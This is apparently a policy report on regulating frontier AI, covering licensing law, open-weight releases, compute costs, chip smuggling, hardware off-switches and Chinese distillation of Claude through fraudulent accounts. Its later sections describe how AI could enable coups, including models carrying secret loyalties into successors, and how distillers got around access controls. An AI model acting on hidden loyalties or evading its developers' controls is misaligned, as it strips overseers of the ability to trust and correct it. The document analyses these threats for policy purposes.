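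The government needs stronger proof for some rules than for others. A requirement to protect weights from theft applies regardless of the model's output, so the government would need only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. A requirement that a model refuse questions about making viruses singles out a subject, so it would probably face "strict scrutiny", under which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher find some support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think a court would find the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons more persuasive than the danger of losing control of a model, which some judges might consider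 too speculative.

Restrictions on open weights are the most exposed to First Amendment challenges because they forbid publication. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The protections have little downside if courts decide that weights are not speech, and could keep the law from being struck down if courts decide that they are.

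### Why Congress would have to act

A president probably could not create a licensing system by executive order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to settle questions of major economic or political importance. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and Mark and Scher are certain that licensing it would count as such a question. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher think it is too weak a basis for restricting the release of models. After the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, LawAI likewise concluded that there was an urgent need for a federal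 statute, whether or not the decision was wise.

Even with a statute, the ordinary procedure for writing rules is slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually has up to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days

That is about eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer comments. At the halving rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a compute threshold that was right at the start would be twice as high as it should be by the end. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from some of these steps, but that would give outsiders less chance to catch the agency's mistakes.

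### Capture and barriers to entry

Regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. The danger is serious in AI because companies employ most of the experts. Smith suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency as the licensing body, but any of these would need its own specialists and computers to check what applicants say. Anderljung and colleagues propose further defences: making officials wait before joining companies they regulated, rotating staff, using independent experts, and involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. These measures make capture less likely but do not solve the shortage of experts, and long waiting periods might discourage some experts from joining the government.

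Licensing may also protect established companies from new rivals. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both supported some form of approval regulation in 2023, which critics can see as an attempt to keep rivals out. Supporters answer that if licences were required only above a high threshold, they would affect only companies that can already afford frontier training. The effect on competition depends on where that threshold lies. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to a $100 million run. Anderljung and colleagues propose that the government subsidise smaller applicants.

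The objection that licensing gives the state too much power is harder to answer. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the American government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and that this threatens free expression. A badly written licensing law would make officials' discretion permanent, but a good one could reduce the danger, since published criteria, deadlines and appeals would constrain officials more than the improvised use of export controls does.

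Subsidies and appeals would do little for developers who want to publish their weights, because a regulator that considered open release of frontier models too dangerous would refuse every such application, however little it cost to apply. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that dependence on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, while openness lets many more people find and repair faults.

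## The case against gatekeepers

Export licences, customer vetting and release licences all need a gatekeeper, someone with the power to decide who else may build, run or release an advanced AI system. Some critics think gatekeeping wastes effort, because dangerous capabilities will spread anyway and society would do better to prepare for them. Others value what people can do with a model they hold themselves. A third group fears the gatekeeper's power. Critics often combine these arguments, but each depends on different facts, so one can fail even if the others hold.

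### Hardening the targets

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for preparation. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights.

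Opponents of gatekeeping think it is impossible to enforce for long. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and as training gets cheaper, a government would need ever harsher measures to enforce its restrictions.

Critics of gatekeeping also worry that if a country's main protection is that few people have a dangerous model, it will have little other defence once someone leaks the weights. Restriction also leaves fewer models on the market, and a flaw in a widely used one exposes every product built on it. In the 2000s, computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

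Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which hinders terrorists whether they got their instructions from a chatbot or a textbook. Governments can help hospitals and schools find and repair flaws in their software. Narayanan and Kapoor also list early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. Some of these measures are regulation, and parts of California's SB 53 would fit this approach well.

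An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument can prove. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers a year. A restriction stops 90 of them in the first year and none in the second, because by then a comparable open-weight model is available. Better defences stop 60 a year in both years, whatever model the attackers use.

| | Successful attacks, year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
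| Restriction only | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Defences only | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Both | 4 | 40 | 44 |

The defences do better than the restriction over two years, but having both is better still. Anyone who rejects the restriction therefore also has to show that it costs too much or draws money and attention away from the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it does both.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. The paper describes a bill that followed the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime to describe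 bomb-making on the internet at all, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. By contrast, the paper predicts that restrictions on AI will grow, because limits on hosted models achieve little unless the government also limits open weights. Supporters of restrictions should therefore say in advance where they would stop.

The case against gatekeepers is weakest on whether defences will be ready. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs far better than any human at finding certain software flaws have been free for years, and that defenders, who know their own systems best, made them standard tools. But defenders also have to fix the flaws, and in 2026 AI found them much faster than organisations could patch them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, that restricting access might help in the short run, and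 that the US government has done little of what they recommend. Lifting restrictions before anyone carries out those recommendations would leave these organisations exposed.

### What open weights allow

People who hold a model's weights can study its internals, retrain it, and repeat another team's experiment on an identical copy. A customer of a hosted model can usually only send it requests, and the provider may change the model between experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. The public would then depend on those companies for much of what it knows about the dangers of their products.

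Open weights also make it easier to compete. A start-up can adapt an open-weight model and sell a service based on it without paying a rival for every request. If one hosting company raises its prices, customers can run the same model elsewhere.

The argument about independence became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. They were unavailable for nearly three weeks, which the institute says disrupted businesses around the world. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it, because even if the supplier stopped publishing new versions, nobody else could switch off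 the company's copy.

A company that relies on open-weight models for that security gives up the strongest models, which are hosted. If it rents its machines, it also depends on the cloud provider. But a business could use a hosted model from day to day and keep an open-weight model as a backup, which would protect it from the worst effects of a sudden shutdown.

### Weights that nobody can recall

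The main objection to open weights is that publishing them is irreversible. If a developer learns that people are using its published model to help make nerve agents, it can only issue a warning.

Supporters reply that the harm to count is the harm a release adds to what people could already do. They call this the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

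Suppose 1,000 people attempt a dangerous project, and 20 would succeed with textbooks, search engines and existing models. If 21 would succeed with a new model, releasing it adds one success, even though all 21 may have used it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks at the time, but that this could change with the next generation.

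The reply fails when a model is the first to offer a dangerous ability. If 200 people would succeed with the model and only 20 without it, the marginal risk is 180 more successes, and the same calculation becomes an argument against release. Claude Mythos Preview was probably such a case in April 2026. It had found thousands of serious flaws in software that people and earlier tools had already searched, so publishing its weights then would have given attackers significant abilities they lacked.

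Small increases can also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of successes by 10%, the total grows from 20 to about 52. The first release adds two successes and the last adds about five, so each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the harm has more than doubled and nobody can withdraw any of the models.

The comparison is only fair if "already available" means available to an attacker. A hosted model and an open-weight one may score the same on a biology test, but an attacker can remove the safeguards only from the open-weight one. Comparing test scores alone therefore understates what the release adds.

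The reply also assumes that the danger comes from users. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, although they consider that risk speculative. They would promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. Published weights stay public, so changing course could affect only later models.

The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest for models that trail the frontier, where the dispute is largely about timing. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that open models are less than a year behind and concludes that a ban can at best delay the problem. A delay is still useful if defenders take advantage of it.

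### Power over the gate

A company that decides who may use its strongest model can always use that model itself. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes this happening at Anthropic in June 2026. The company's researchers were using Fable and the more powerful Mythos to automate much of their work on new AI, while safeguards in Fable stopped outsiders from using it to develop frontier models. Anthropic at first hid these safeguards from users, then disclosed them after an outcry. It said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's lead. A company that only wanted to hold back its competitors might have done the same, and outsiders cannot tell which motive applies. Transformer therefore thinks people should ask who ought to make such decisions, regardless of Anthropic's reasons.

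Governments have interests of their own too. In the same month that the US government restricted Fable, the Financial Times reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Both may be justified, but a government that uses a model for cyberattacks is not a neutral judge of who else should have it.

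Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how people who control AI could use it to take over a country. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that check, because the plotters would need only the few people who direct the systems.

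Openly replacing soldiers and officials with AI is only one way to seize power. A model with a secret loyalty could help build its successors and pass that loyalty on to systems that armies and ministries later bought. A group that kept the best AI to itself could also set thousands of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design, while the institutions that should stop it had nothing comparable. A strict gatekeeper makes this easier by keeping strong systems away from everyone who might resist.

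Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want audits, shared access for several independent parties, and rules against using AI to seize power that bind chief executives and heads of state. They do not conclude that everyone should have access. Sharing access this way seems a better answer to concentrated power than publishing the weights, which Shevlane argued may most help those who already have money or authority. A company with 100,000 chips could run far more copies of a published model than a citizens' group with ten. The fear of concentrated power is a much better argument for having several gatekeepers who can check one another than for having none.

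### Ball's private regulators

Ball's 2025 framework is an attempt to have several gatekeepers. He distrusts a single federal regulator, partly because AI companies might capture it. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies also stand to lose work to AI, and they could lobby the agency to hold AI back, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's advice. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not had the money to enforce the chip controls properly, although both parties support them.

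Under his scheme, a government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could join one of these bodies or stay out. Developers that joined would undergo annual audits. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a member's model could not sue that developer for damages under tort law, which covers wrongful injuries and losses.

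If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to cheat 10,000 people, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. They could sue the developer if the model had escaped from the developer's own test environment and cheated them. The developer would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares the protection to that of telephone network owners, who are not liable for frauds committed by phone.

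Developers might all choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax body. But if one body had certified the three largest developers, revoking its licence would remove that protection from all three because of one company's failure. The commission might hesitate to do so, as Switzerland's regulator did with Credit Suisse.

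The scheme also shifts losses onto victims, since a fraudster often cannot repay what he took. Ball suggests lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of damage. And the offer attracts only developers that fear lawsuits, because one that expected to win in court would have little reason to accept yearly audits.

### Approval without a standard

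In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up officially voluntary tests of frontier models. That month, in *What Should Be Done* on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice. The government had forced Fable off the market, and OpenAI was providing GPT-5.6 to only a few American companies at the government's request.

His main complaint was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval, including the officials who would give it. He expected that without a standard, they would refuse every time. Carpenter (2024) had already warned that drug-style approval might be a poor fit for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are.

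Ball thinks delay is expensive because developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts 16 weeks, a four-week delay takes away a quarter of it, though the loss is smaller if the government holds up the rivals as well. He also thinks delay harms safety, because Anthropic could have watched how large numbers of people used Fable and learned which of its very strict safeguards to relax. Above all, he fears a future in which only the already powerful can use the strongest AI, out of public view.

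He calls the government's security concerns legitimate and blames the officials and allies who had spent the previous year playing them down. He also had an interest in the outcome. He was about to join OpenAI to build a team that would shape its policy on frontier AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He disclosed the move and said the proposal was his own.

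Ball still favours private auditors licensed by the government, who would begin by checking whether each developer follows its own safety plan. He accepts that this lets companies set their own tests, but argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn how. He is now more open to compulsory certification than he was in 2025. Certification could remain optional, with legal protection for developers that obtain it, or the government could require it of the largest developers. He praises a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would make independent audits mandatory. A certificate that a large developer needed in order to operate would be a licence, even if a private body issued it.

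## Does hardware still limit who can build and run dangerous systems?

Audits, licences and customer checks apply mainly to companies at the frontier. These measures protect the public only while nobody outside those companies can build or run an equally dangerous system. Advocates of hardware-first controls believe that a shortage of chips keeps outsiders from doing so, but the compute needed for any given ability has been falling quickly.

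### The price of a fixed ability

Roodman and Bye measured part of this fall for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). For various dates over three years, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

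Across the five tests, the price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. Four such quarters leave 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original price, which is roughly a 13-fold fall each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost:

after one year: $1,000,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $77,000

after two years: $1,000,000 ÷ 13² ≈ $5,900

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter. Two years later they fall by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. At that slower rate, the same job would still cost about $45,000 after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, so some of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

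Other measures give slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models reason for longer before they answer and so use more compute. The two sets of results are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who wants one fixed result and always switches to the cheapest model that can deliver it, while Zhu follows prices across the whole market. An attacker who needs one known ability is more like Roodman and Bye's buyer.

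All these figures are for running a model that already exists. Luna answers exam questions for almost nothing because OpenAI had already paid to develop it. The developer of the next frontier model has to beat the best models of its time, so it has no fixed target.

Training a model to a fixed level is getting cheaper too, but more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the compute required, which range from six to eight months. An eight-month halving time reduces the compute required about 2.8-fold a year. AI chips have also doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Together, these trends make training to a fixed level about four times cheaper each year, so a $1 billion training run would cost about $250 million after one year and $60 million after two.

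### Old abilities for many, new ones for a few

Cheaper training also helps the companies that are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and depends on chip prices. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on algorithms. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a higher level of performance, so the largest investors reach levels that nobody has reached before.

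Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford to train one, but a company with millions to spend could train something far better. The best-funded developer's advantage shrinks only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can improve them very little.

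Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models trained by the largest investors and spread to others later. In the meantime, the leaders can use their better models to build defences, though attackers may still keep the advantage in some fields, such as biotechnology. A lead also doesn't make older models safer, so one that can guide a beginner through making a virus can still do so after the leading company has built a better model.

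Both effects are visible in recent data. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

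Publishing weights speeds up the access effect, because people who download a model don't have to train one. The strongest open-weight models come from China, whose developers have worked under American chip controls since October 2022. The gap between these models and the frontier is a rough indication of how well the controls work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How far behind are open models?* estimate that gap on several kinds of test.

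| Test | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare for public questions, either deliberately or because the questions turn up in their training data. The cybersecurity figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI earlier estimated the overall lag at three months, so there is no sign that it is shrinking.

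A single strong release can make the gap look smaller than it is. When the Chinese start-up MoonshotAI announced its open-weight model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, the company compared it with other models on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but the stronger Fable 5 on only 12. It came third on an independent index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

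Epoch AI found early in 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. These lags start from a model's release, so they leave out any time the company had the model to itself and understate the company's lead.

### Chips, copying and people

A large shortage of compute can produce quite a short lag. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If training also becomes four times more efficient each year, the leader's effective compute grows 16-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about where the leader was ten months earlier:

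lag = log 10 ÷ log 16 ≈ 0.83 years

By the same formula, a lag of four to seven months would mean the leader had only two and a half to five times as much effective compute. The estimate is rough because companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and the formula assumes that everyone knows the same techniques. But it suggests that chip controls would delay Chinese developers by less than a year, even if the controls left them with a tenth of the compute. If the real gap in compute is more than fivefold, Chinese developers must be making up for it in some other way.

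One way is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The second developer gets some of the first model's abilities without paying to discover how to produce them. Some developers have used false accounts to collect the answers. Distillation works only on a model that the copier can access, so if it is important, the lag should be longest for abilities that American companies hold back. The cybersecurity lag is two or three months longer than the overall lag, which is consistent with this, though the difference might come from the tests themselves.

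Chinese developers can also buy training data they lack. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms build this data and sell it to Chinese laboratories, and argues that existing US law could stop the sales. The effect of talent is the hardest to measure. Pilz and colleagues expected the leading companies' researchers to widen the gap with discoveries others lacked. A gap of only a few months suggests that such discoveries soon leak out, or that Chinese researchers make their own.

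Chips still matter to China. Chiu (2026) reports in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that the country's new immersion lithography tools, which print circuits onto chips, are not yet ready for production, although American and allied companies are speeding up their development by continuing to service equipment there. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts China's exposure to disruptions in the chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. The published lags do not show how much of the delay comes from chips, and that share probably differs between training a model and serving it to millions of people.

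### Smuggled chips

The lag also reflects how the chip controls work in practice, including the chips that get past them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traced three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Their suppliers bundled the chips into much larger contracts.
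- Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The first two figures are small because Kondi counted only chips named in the documents, and the report warns that both almost certainly understate the total. The third is large, but an import into Southeast Asia does not prove that the chips went on to China.

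Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as two countries classifying the same goods differently.

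At about $30,000 a chip, the price the universities paid, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips. If these were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran as one cluster at 40% of their peak speed, they would pass the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A leak of 100,000 chips would be serious, but it is only about an eighth of the number that the US government licensed for Chinese companies in six months.

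Prosecutors and customs officers catch some of this trade. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four US federal cases since 2025 that involve shell companies, false paperwork and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026; value in Singapore dollars). In October they stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Together the two seizures come to less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found.

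Sellers do not seem very worried about getting caught. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes Chinese companies that openly advertise restricted chips in their catalogues, including some that offer to send them on to Russia. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs that developers used Blackwell chips for Chinese AI models. Those chips need not have been smuggled, because Chinese companies could legally rent time on them abroad until 19 November 2026.

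### Controls inside the chip

If a chip could report its location or refuse to work without permission, smuggling it would achieve much less. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates how close 20 such hardware controls are to practical use. Some controls receive more than one rating, depending on how strong a version a government wants.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
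|---|---|---|
| Ready now | Export controls, data-centre inspections, monitoring of power use, cutting off cloud customers | Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Needs engineering | Location checks by signal timing, chip registries, customer verification for compute | Customers can split their work among several cloud companies |
| Needs research | Counters that limit a chip's operations, proof of what a chip trained, off-switches | No working prototypes |
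| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve with cryptographic keys | Nobody has settled who would hold the keys, or what happens if one party does not answer |

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could check the locations of chips around the world by timing their replies, and would cost less than $1 million over several years. This makes the industry's objections to the Chip Security Act look weaker, though a wealthy smuggler might still find ways to fake the signals.

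The controls that could stop a training run are much further away. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the controls would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted their worldwide pause mechanism ready before 2027 or 2028.

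Chips have enough room for a built-in off-switch. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block disables part of the chip unless the block keeps receiving a valid licence. Each block has up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because a block would also need protection against attackers who disturb its voltage or measure its power use to extract its secrets.

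How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee would mostly tamper with software, which existing security features can make difficult. A state laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, but could hardly do this to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can break. A state could do more damage by planting a flaw in the design or at the factory, because every chip would then carry it.

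Even perfect chips would not solve two further problems. A developer can divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting limit. Training the BLOOM language model took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could in theory present as 58 jobs of 10²². Start-ups have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, on machines on different continents connected by ordinary internet lines. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 280 times as many, so this method is still far from the frontier. If it catches up, regulators will no longer be able to find a frontier training run by looking for one enormous data centre.

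Ansari also has a political worry, that remote off-switches would give the few countries that produce advanced chips power over everyone else's computers. Countries that import the chips have good reason to refuse the switches.

### Export controls on published weights

Hardware controls also do little about weights that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

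Two events in June 2026 show why the choice of chokepoint matters. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips, according to Lawfare. It took effect at once because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and could switch them off. The next day Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use them, and advertised the model's "borderless access". Even if the department had objected, nobody could have switched off the downloaded copies.

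The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by covering only the weights of closed models. Just Security defended that choice, arguing that controls on information that is already public would leak and damage American influence. It preferred judging each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release, which has to be done before publication.

After a model is published, governments can still withhold the chips and cloud services that people need to run it on a large scale. They can also obstruct the developer's next model by restricting its access to chips, training data or other companies' models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. Listing a developer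 would make its next model harder to build, but would not remove the copies of its earlier models that people had already downloaded.

Beijing controls a more effective chokepoint. Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If it barred Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, criminals elsewhere could no longer download them, and the open-weight lag might grow quickly without any change in the supply of chips. The Chinese state would still have the models, so American policy would need to track the lag in what Beijing can use separately from the lag in what the public can download.

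### What still takes a great deal of hardware

Building a frontier model remains extremely expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. All the hardware that might have gone missing between Malaysia and China in two years was worth about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in those three months. Criminal gangs and most governments cannot compete with spending on this scale, and smuggling on the scale seen so far would not give them enough hardware to do so.

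Running a strong model takes much less hardware than building one, but often more than a home computer. If each of Kimi-K3's parameters takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 35 of them to hold one copy. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $1 million to buy, though renting them for a week would cost far less. These costs keep out casual users, but not an organised criminal group or a small state.

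Compute matters more when the task is large. Someone with 35 chips might search one program for flaws, while a company with 100,000 could run thousands of copies of a model at once and let each work for days. Rules about who can buy or rent large numbers of chips can therefore still limit large-scale use after the model's weights are public.

The protection weakens as running costs fall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that the world could soon run nearly two billion AI agents at once if they used cheap models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, is somewhat reassured that frontier models are also getting cheaper to run, which makes the threat from open models smaller than it appears. That is true of the commercial threat, but it does not help against an attacker whom the frontier companies would turn away, since he will use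 an open-weight model even if a better hosted one costs the same.

Hardware still limits who can build the most capable systems and who can run many copies of them. But it offers little protection against someone who needs only a few copies of a model that is several months old.

### Measuring the lag for each danger

How much those months are worth depends on the danger, and can't be judged from an average over many abilities. For each dangerous ability, evaluators would need to know when a company first had a model that could do the job, even an unreleased one. They would also need to know when an open-weight model could first do it with its safeguards removed, and how many chips that took.

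Cybersecurity comes closest to having such a figure, with downloadable models six to seven months behind the frontier. A security team that gets the frontier model on the first day and needs 20 weeks to fix the flaws in its systems would finish at least six weeks before attackers could download an equivalent. If the lag were four months, as it is on the combined index, the team would be exposed for about three weeks. For biological weapons, even the longer lag might not help much, because developing a vaccine or persuading every DNA supplier to screen its orders could take years.

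The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a partial test of how much of the lag comes from hardware. If limited compute is holding Chinese developers back, the rule should lengthen the lag in the models they train from 2027 onwards, provided that Washington enforces it and does not license many more chips in the meantime. If Chinese developers have less compute but the lag stays at six or seven months, copying, bought data and their own research matter more than the hardware they lost.

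## Do access controls keep out the people they target?

Copying an American model can make up for a lack of chips only if the copier can access the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it has repeatedly caught Chinese developers using Claude on a large scale. People get past access controls by using false identities, going through an authorised customer or supplier, or opening an account and lying about what it is for.

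### False identities

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. They had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look strange for one busy customer, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. The companies reached Claude through resellers that open accounts under false names. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once, and new ones replaced those that Anthropic closed.

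Anthropic then tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most, but the figures in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
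| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ. But closing accounts did not stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000.

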